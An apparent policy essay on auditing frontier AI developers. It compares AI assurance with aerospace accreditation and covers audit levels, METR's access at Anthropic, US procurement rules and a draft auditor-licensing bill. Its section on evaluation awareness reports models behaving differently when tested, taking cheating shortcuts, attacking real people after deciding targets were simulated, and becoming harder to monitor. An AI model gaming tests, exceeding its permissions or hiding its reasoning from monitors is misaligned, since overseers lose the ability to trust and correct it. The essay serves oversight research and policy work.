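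The AIUC-1 certification comes closer to testing the product. The AI Underwriting Company created it for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or issuing refunds. Desai reports that the company and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer the certification together with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on how a service company protects its customers' data. The combined offering includes technical tests of the agent every quarter.

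Quarterly tests are much more frequent than Nadcap's audits, which can be two years apart, but software also changes much faster than a furnace. If a vendor updates its agent every two weeks, a quarterly test covers about one version in six. The agent may also run on another company's model, in which case testing the agent shows little about how that company trained the model or protects its weights. AIUC-1 could be useful to a business buying a customer-service agent, but a government worried about what happens inside a frontier developer would need an assessment of that developer rather than of the agent's vendor.

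### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers themselves. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, and each higher level requires the auditor to have deeper access. "Black-box" access lets the auditor send requests to a model and read the replies. "White-box" access lets the auditor inspect everything inside the model, including the weights, and "gray-box" access falls between the two.

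| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Capabilities that need skilled testing; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
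| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; past incidents; interviews across departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; practices that differ from policy | Faults in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; the right to examine any decision and interview anyone relevant | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
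| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering; checks on the computer hardware; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion methods that the designers had never thought of |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, but by those estimates the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost about 27 times the rough average of $11,000 for a Nadcap audit. A leading AI developer could easily afford that, but a small one might not be able to.

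In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1, and could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment, and they were unsure of both dates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, which would gain work if these levels were required. The scale is still useful because auditors who use it must admit what they could have missed.

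A buyer should pay particular attention to fraud. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, and an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Sapa, the aluminium maker that falsified test results for 19 years, might have passed an audit of either kind. AAL-2 auditors can still repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, and they can compare statistical patterns in a model's output to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

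Higher levels of the scale also cover more of the company, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a false picture of its developer. A developer may guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a stronger internal model with fewer restrictions. It may protect the public service from hackers but leave its training servers exposed, and a thief who copied the weights could then run the model without the public safeguards. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may do harm once someone connects it to other software and lets it work for hours. An audit may also be out of date within a week if the developer relaxes a filter, which is one reason it is hard to decide how long an approval should last.

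Nadcap can accredit a single process, so a customer that only needs a shop's heat treating can rely on that accreditation and ignore the shop's plating line. An AI developer's public and internal models are harder to separate because they share staff, servers and sometimes weights, so a weakness in one can easily become a weakness in the other.

### When a model recognises the test

Sapa's technicians changed how they worked when auditors came, but the metal they tested stayed the same. An AI model may itself behave differently during a test, even if everyone at the developer is honest.

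Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of the runs in one of the institute's tests. A model may consider this without acting on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a separate Anthropic measure based on tools that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic's reviewing system linked awareness of the test to a specific choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

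Models can do worse in safety tests than in real use, which is the opposite of what an assessor would fear. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was about. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

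A small experiment on another Anthropic model fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% with one added line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the added line revealed roughly what the test was for, and that kind of hint mattered in OpenAI's study too. Assessors should therefore hide the purpose of a test as carefully as they hide the fact that it is a test.

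The effect on what a pass is worth can be large. Suppose that one model in ten has some dangerous tendency, that models without it always pass, and that the test catches 80% of the models that have it. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous after all is:

0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 2%

If most dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 10% of them, the chance becomes:

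0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9%

The chance was 10% before the test, so in the second case the pass barely changed it. These numbers are invented. In practice nobody knows what share of dangerous models a test catches, so it is hard to judge how much evidence a pass provides.

A developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a failed test by arguing that the model knew the test wasn't real. During one of AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise assessors to treat bad behaviour in a test as important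 evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Testers often spot this awareness by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but they don't always have access to it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which AISI had the full reasoning of three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. An assessor who compares two developers should report such differences, because the developer that shares more gives the assessor more chances to find faults.

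The reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI, including audits before release, was likely to change. By December, AISI's own tests indicated that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness of a test. If so, when no model mentions being tested, the test may have been realistic, or the models may have stopped writing down their suspicions.

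### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has recently had some of the deepest access a developer has given an outsider. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like". Anthropic had pledged, in the White House accord and elsewhere, to use outside evaluators. It argues that they can examine evidence too sensitive to publish.

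METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A large speedup could lead to dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

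This is about 28 weeks of work for one person, compared with two to five days for a typical Nadcap audit. METR's assessment resembles AAL-2 in its length and its use of interviews and internal records, but it covered a single question. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also didn't try the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed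 up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Another team might have reached a different conclusion from the same records, and outsiders have no way to find out. Nadcap's buyers have less of this problem because their task groups receive the complete audit file. An AI buyer would be in a similar position if its own experts could read the full report in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest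 giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

Access to private records still makes a difference. Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had more reason to think the threshold was some way off.

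In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer as a "no" in a survey of how employees used the company's models. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on that survey, which METR also criticised for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since, and it called the report's own evidence inadequate. Nadcap's reviewers similarly send back a weak account of a fault's cause from a shop whose parts may be good.

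### Three audit questions in Nadcap's style

The three questions below cover only what an assessor could establish now. They leave out "Is the model safe?", which would be useless as a yes-or-no question on a Nadcap checklist because no agreed evidence would settle it. The time limits are examples, since no published specification gives the right numbers.

*Did every account that read or copied the weights of the developer's most capable model in the past 90 days have written approval at the time?*

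The assessor would need a list of every place where the developer stores the weights, the dated access approvals, and the raw access logs from the storage systems instead of a summary from the security team. A short program could compare every log entry with the approvals, whereas a heat-treating auditor follows a few jobs through the shop. The assessor should also watch someone try to open the weights from an account without approval. If the attempt succeeds, the developer fails the check, even if every log entry matches an approval.

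A positive answer would not show that the approved people are trustworthy or that the list of storage places is complete. An old copy on a forgotten server would not appear in the logs. Someone who controls the logs could also have edited them, which is why AAL-4 calls for logs that reveal tampering.

*Before its latest release, did the developer complete every test that its safety policy required, on the same version that it released?*

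Developers rewrite their policies, so the assessor would first need the version in force on the day of the release. The assessor would also need the dated raw results of each test and a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, which should match the fingerprint of the model that customers now use. The filters, tools and instructions used in the tests should also match those in the customers' version, or the developer should explain the differences. The assessor would then repeat a few tests chosen at random. These checks could expose a developer that tested an early version, kept training it and released the result, or one that ran a test five times and reported only the best score.

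A yes would show that the developer kept its promise, but the promise might give little assurance, because the policy might require only weak tests and the model might have recognised that it was being tested. A yes also would not cover a more powerful model that the developer uses only internally.

*When the developer's monitoring flags one of its own AI agents for an action beyond its permissions, does a named employee investigate within 24 hours and record the cause?*

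To check how a developer handles alerts, the assessor would need all the alerts from the past six months, including those that staff dismissed. The assessor would pick 20, follow each from the alert to the correction, and check whether the same fault came back. It would also help to trigger a harmless false alert without warning the people on duty, and to interview some of them in private. Private interviews might have exposed the fraud at Sapa.

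A yes would not show how many forbidden actions the monitoring missed. Companies commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this kind of oversight is getting harder. A developer that monitors less can also pass more easily because it has fewer alerts to investigate, and a task group would need to fix this flaw in the question. The assessor should therefore record what share of the agents' actions the monitoring system checks, and plant some forbidden actions to see how many it catches.

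## What do governments ask for now when they buy AI?

US agencies ask AI vendors for documents, promises and permission to run tests. As of December 2026, none of the main federal rules on buying AI requires an outside assessor to examine how a model behaves. Agencies do require outside assessments under FedRAMP and CMMC, but these cover the security of cloud services and contractors' networks.

| Rule | What the vendor must show | Who checks | Outside assessment |
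|---|---|---|---|
| White House memo on buying AI, April 2025 | Mostly whatever the agency writes into the contract | The agency | Not required |
| White House memo on "unbiased" AI, December 2025 | A usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs | The agency | Not required |
| General Services Administration (GSA) contract clause, October 2026 | Subcontractors' attestations, records of its own checks on them, and notice of violations and weakened safeguards | The contracting officer; the government may also run its own tests | Not required |
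| Pentagon AI security framework, ordered by Congress in December 2025 | Security measures that the Pentagon has to specify | The Pentagon has to decide | Possible, if the Pentagon adds the framework to CMMC |

### The two White House memos

The Office of Management and Budget sets management rules for federal agencies. Its memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI quickly and at a reasonable cost. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists competition and avoiding dependence on a single vendor among the memo's aims in its entry *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*. The memo also requires agencies to update their policies on privacy, intellectual property and data.

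Avoiding dependence on one vendor helps with enforcement, because an agency that can switch vendors can more easily reject one. But the memo sets no test that a model must pass. For high-impact uses, such as decisions about benefits, a companion memo requires the agency itself to test the system and write an impact assessment before using it.

The second memo, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), calls for more specific evidence but on a narrower subject. It carries out a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and requires agencies to include two principles in new contracts for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts, and it must be ideologically neutral.

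The agency must ask every vendor for four things: the acceptable use policy, a summary "card" for the model or its data, guides for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Leading developers generally publish the first three, so a vendor can often comply by handing over existing documents. An agency that wants more can ask for the results of the vendor's bias tests, the instructions that steer the model's answers, or details of any training outside the United States. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

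Agencies may not get good answers even when they ask. Many buy AI through a reseller or as part of another company's software, and the Office of Management and Budget accepts that what they learn will depend on how willing the developer is to cooperate. It also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. A high-assurance audit requires access to the weights, so an agency that wanted one would probably have to send someone to the developer's premises.

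Under the memo, agencies should state in the contract that the relevant requirements are "material" to eligibility and payment. This helps them end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. It should also help in a False Claims Act case, although an agency that kept paying the vendor despite knowing of a violation would weaken its case.

The government moved quickly. The executive order came out in July 2025, the memo followed in December, and agencies had to update their policies by 11 March 2026, less than eight months after the order. CMMC took almost six years to reach contracts. The obvious difference is that the memo calls for documents, whereas CMMC needed a new supply of trained and approved assessors. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where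 practicable.

### The GSA contract clause

GSA, which houses FedRAMP, runs standing contracts that other agencies can order from, so its terms reach much of the government. It published a first draft of an AI clause in March 2026 and a revised one on 17 June, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The final text took effect on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to its main set of standing contracts in November.

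GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a standing exception to its own regulations. The clause works as policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation after another round of public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). This let GSA put the clause into use quickly, but GSA could also withdraw it just as quickly. Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts.

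The clause is mainly about protecting government data. It also has several provisions on the model's behaviour:

- The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective.
- It has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards, makes it more biased or degrades its performance.
- The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses.
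- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.

The right to test is potentially the strongest of these, because it lets the buyer check the product without relying on the supplier's records. But GSA's clause doesn't require the government to test. It also doesn't define a safe result, whereas a Nadcap supplier can read the questions before the audit.

The seven-day notice could be useful too, since a developer can change a model overnight. However, the contractor decides whether a change is material, and a contractor that only resells the model may not know the developer has changed it. An agency could catch some unreported changes by running the same tests every week and comparing the results.

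For most of the other obligations, the contractor supplies its own evidence. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, says that contractors show compliance through contract terms with subcontractors, the subcontractors' attestations, and records of how they vetted them. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours. Before CMMC, the Pentagon relied on contractors' own evidence in much the same way.

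GSA changed the clause after more than 75 comments on the June draft, many of them from industry. The changes did not all favour vendors:

| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | Banned embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" | Mostly drops this and asks for reasonable efforts at accuracy |
| Vetting of AI subcontractors | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" |
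| Suspending a model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Subcontractors covered | Depended on their role | Only those that handle government data |

Under the final clause, a vendor also owes no more than 25% of the affected order's value for the removal of its system after a termination for cause. On a hypothetical $4 million order, the limit would be $1 million. A large developer would probably worry more about losing future government business.

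### The Pentagon's security framework

In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it buys. The framework must cover risks such as model theft, tampering with training data, and insider threats. Congress wanted it to build on existing standards and programmes, including CMMC, and to be strictest for the most capable systems.

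The order doesn't bind any vendor until the Pentagon puts the framework into its contract rules. The act's June 2026 deadline was for a progress report to Congress. If the Pentagon uses CMMC's structure, some AI developers could need an outside assessment of how they protect their weights. Assessors already know how to examine that kind of security, but the assessment would reveal little about whether the model itself was safe.

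### May an agency rely on a private standard?

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from private voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be impractical or conflict with other law. An agency that writes its own standard instead has to explain why. The act also requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to coordinate public and private conformity assessment to avoid needless duplication.

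OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, explains how to apply the act to both purchasing and regulation. Under the circular, agencies should consider private conformity assessment where it meets their needs. An agency could therefore ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, or accept reports from accredited assessors, without a new law on AI. It would still have to justify the requirement under the ordinary purchasing rules, which generally favour open competition.

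Under the circular, a consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process, hear appeals and work by consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Nadcap's task groups have some of these features, since buyers and suppliers both help write the criteria. A group of AI developers that wrote rules for itself would probably not meet the balance requirement. An agency could still use the group's standard, but the law's preference for consensus standards wouldn't apply to it.

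Agencies can legally rely on a good private standard, but nobody has yet written one that sets limits for a frontier model's behaviour. The law therefore isn't the main obstacle to an AI assurance requirement.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might eventually lead to such standards. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed it on 29 September 2026, and Mascellino reports that they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. A company doesn't have to follow the accord to sell to the government.

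It describes four layers of control. In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for them:

| Layer | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from getting into other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | 31 December 2026 |
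| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The layers are sensible because an internal team can work on a model every day and an outside auditor can check whether that team is doing its job. Reports to a board committee make it harder for one executive to hide a bad finding. If Sapa had sent its technicians' complaints to independent directors, it might have stopped falsifying test results years earlier.

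The order of the dates is less sensible. Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. It will have to agree on a fee and scope without settled criteria, or wait for the standards and rush the contract. Each company also writes its own standards, so all six could differ, and an auditor could truthfully report that a company met a standard that was too weak.

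The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying the auditor will "monitor model safety". The September text gives the auditor the more precise job of assessing whether the company's controls work. An auditor could do that well without having an opinion on whether the model is safe.

A company that misses a date faces no penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation and mentions that laws or regulations might follow. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

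The accord therefore has the same weakness as the early version of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, but it asks for outside auditors from the start. It also has only six signatories, so reporters and officials can easily notice which ones have not hired an auditor. They will find it much harder to notice when an audit has a narrow scope.

### Auditors' proposals for auditors

The accord sets no qualifications for the external auditor. In November 2026, two people from firms that sell assessments called for such qualifications. One was Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, and the other wrote the Federal News Network commentary, which carries the name of the audit firm A-LIGN.

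Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors. They should disclose their commercial ties to a developer before starting work, use defined criteria, explain their methods and accept an independent quality review. Their reports should say what they examined and what they left out. Desai also notes that experts on model behaviour and experts on auditing have different skills, and neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

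Most of this would help. For example, a statement of scope would show a buyer if an auditor had examined only the public chatbot, and an independent quality review would make a careless report more likely to be caught. But the developer would still choose and pay its assessor, which is the arrangement the Gujarat experiment replaced.

A strict accreditation rule would favour firms like Desai's, which already sells accredited AI assurance. It could exclude METR unless METR went through an accreditation process designed for commercial audit firms. A better rule might let assessors qualify by showing they can find faults, for example in a test where the organisers have planted some.

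### A federal licence for auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have the government decide who is qualified by creating a licence for "independent verification organizations". The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI testing centre, would grant the licence and could revoke it. The bill was a discussion draft in June 2026 and did not yet have a number. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are named as its sponsors.

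The audits would apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates, and have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the act becoming law and get an audit every six months. The rule would not cover a developer that built a dangerous model with less computing power. Unlike a purchasing rule, it would apply to large frontier developers whether or not they want the government's business.

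The auditor would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to report any important limits on that access. If it later learned that a finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell the director, and the developer would have seven more to respond. The approval would therefore be much less likely to go out of date than a certificate that lasts two or three years.

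The draft would change two of the three parts of the incentive inequality for auditors, the chance of discovery (p) and the auditor's loss (L), but would do little about the profit that a false pass protects (F):

- F would stay high, because the developer would choose its auditor and presumably pay it. An auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, but it could still depend on one or two clients.
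- p could rise, because the director could order an extra audit to reproduce the first one's findings. The draft doesn't require a random sample of such audits.
- L would include the loss of the licence. But people harmed by a catastrophe could sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence.

There is a case for protecting auditors from lawsuits, since few firms would take the work if one mistake could cost them billions. But the draft goes further than it needs to, because it would protect even grossly careless auditors. A cap on damages could have kept auditors in business while leaving them partly liable.

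A developer that refused an audit, denied access, failed to report or lied in its report could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. For one violation lasting a year, the maximum would be $365 million, which is 73% of a company's revenue if it takes in $500 million a year, but less than 1% if it takes in $50 billion. The draft sets no such fine for a developer that submits to the audit, gets a bad result and does nothing about it. That developer must only describe the corrective actions it has taken, "if any", although the director could write stricter rules and the auditor could refer some violations to the Attorney General.

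The standard is also a problem. Before granting a licence, the director must find that the auditor's methods are adequate to ensure "acceptable" mitigation of catastrophic risk. The draft counts mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. An auditor who guesses that the benefits will be worth $50 billion would pass it, and one who guesses $5 billion would fail it. No current test can ensure that a model lacks hidden goals, so the director would have to either license nobody or accept weaker evidence than the draft requires.

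The requirement would expire three years after the act became law unless Congress renewed it, which leaves time for only four or five audits of each developer. The early expiry would let Congress correct a bad design but give firms less reason to train auditors. The draft also has a section on "federalization" of state laws on AI model development, so it could displace audit rules that states such as Illinois have passed.

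### Britain starts with the auditors' skills

The British government chose a slower approach. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying individual assessors, certifying their methods, and accrediting firms. It preferred to start with individuals because there weren't yet enough settled standards to judge methods or firms against.

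The department planned to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, list the skills that assessors need, and work out what information developers should give assessors. A separate £11 million fund would support new assurance methods. None of this makes assurance a condition of selling AI to the British government.

This order of work makes sense because assessors can be tested on their understanding of model testing before experts agree on what result a model should achieve. Nadcap could recruit auditors with decades of experience in an established trade, but the AI assurance field has to train many of its own. The British plan would do less about incentives. Training would help assessors find problems, but those who depend on a developer's fees would still have the same reason not to report them.

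### When the buyer wants fewer limits

An assurance requirement works only if the buyer wants a safer product. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon, as the buyer, used its power to oppose limits that Anthropic considered necessary for safety.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon refused any restrictions beyond the law, arguing that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

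The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, a label that can keep a company's products out of military contracts. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

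Both sides have a reasonable argument. A military can't easily make plans that depend on a tool whose maker might object to a mission, and a software company, unlike a government, can't be voted out. An aircraft maker would also refuse to buy from a heat treater that wanted a say in where the aircraft flew. But an AI developer usually knows more than its customer about where its model fails, so a limit on use can be a technical warning as well as a political opinion. Makers of other military equipment also set limits on how it can be operated safely.

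A developer's ability to update, restrict or withdraw a model after discovering a fault is a useful safety control, but the appeals court in this dispute accepted that a similar kind of influence could be a danger to the buyer. A government could address both concerns by letting the developer fix faults only with the government's approval. It would have to write this into the contract before a fault appeared.

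Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) points out that GSA's first draft clause came out soon after the dispute became public. The timing doesn't prove that one caused the other. The final clause overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, so if a developer puts its safety limits only in those terms, some of those limits might not apply to the government.

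The Pentagon also showed it was willing to exclude Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, which Boeing couldn't realistically do with its only fuselage supplier. Several of Anthropic's rivals sold comparable models, so the threat was believable. The government could use the same power to support a safety requirement. But a developer that has seen Anthropic lose military business for limiting how its models are used has a reason to keep its own limits loose.

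## Could a government buyer make accreditation work for AI?

A developer that cares only about money accepts an accreditation requirement when:

S × m > C

S is the yearly sales the developer would lose without approval, m is the share of those sales it keeps as profit, and C is the yearly cost of complying. C includes the assessor's fee, staff time and the cost of any changes the developer has to make to pass, such as moving the release date of a new model.

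### How much leverage does the US government have?

Announcements of AI contracts usually give the ceiling, the most the government may spend, which can be many times what it has committed. In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with ceilings of $200 million each, according to its AI office (CDAO, 2025). *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*, from GovConWire, reports that the Pentagon legally committed only $1.9 million to OpenAI at signing. It may have committed more since. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1.9 million in 20 minutes and $200 million in a day and a half.

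The federal totals show the same gap. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts obligated spending on AI contracts at $7.2 billion in 2026, up from $675 million in 2024, and the contracts' potential value at $91.8 billion. These totals cover every kind of AI supplier. Even if OpenAI had received the whole $7.2 billion in one year, it would have been about 14% of the company's revenue.

Anthropic has disclosed more about its government sales because it had to describe its losses in court. It expected more than $500 million a year from the public sector and stood to lose over $150 million of that immediately, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic had a reason to make the damage look large, but even $500 million is only about 1.5% of its annual revenue at the rate of early 2026, when it took in $16.3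 billion in six months (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). The company kept growing after the Pentagon excluded it. Its revenue then passed $30 billion, presumably as a yearly rate, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*.

Federal sales may also be less profitable than other sales. Under an October 2026 agreement with GSA, agencies get 40% off Anthropic's usage prices and don't have to buy a minimum amount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). If a service normally sells for $100 and costs $50 to provide, the discount cuts the profit from $50 to $10. Having no minimum lets an agency leave easily, but the government also has not promised the developer any purchases in return for complying.

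The table applies the formula to a developer of OpenAI's size. It uses two invented figures, a 30% profit on each sale and a 10% loss of sales while a new model is delayed. The audit costs $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderate-assurance audit. The delay lasts three months and costs the developer $375 million in profit.

| Yearly sales at stake | Profit | Worth a $1 million audit? | Worth the delay? |
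|---|---|---|---|
| $1.9 million, OpenAI's Pentagon money at signing | $0.6 million | No | No |
| $200 million, the whole ceiling in one year | $60 million | Yes | No |
| $500 million, Anthropic's expected public-sector sales | $150 million | Yes | No |
| $1.5 billion, with contractors included | $450 million | Yes | Yes |

Federal purchasing is therefore probably enough to make a developer pay for an audit, but not to make it hold back an important model because of the result. Some developers would accept a delay anyway, out of conscience or fear of an accident. A government contract also brings prestige and, with the Pentagon, a two-way exchange of data. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) found this exchange in all four agreements. But a scheme that depends on developers valuing these things highly is weaker than one backed by sales.

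### Adding contractors, banks and insurers

The last row of the table depends on flow-down. The government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), which draws lessons for AI policy from cybersecurity purchasing rules. If contractors spent 1% of that on AI models (another invented figure) and had to buy from accredited developers, the requirement would cover $7.6 billion of annual sales, or about $1.5 billion for each of five developers.

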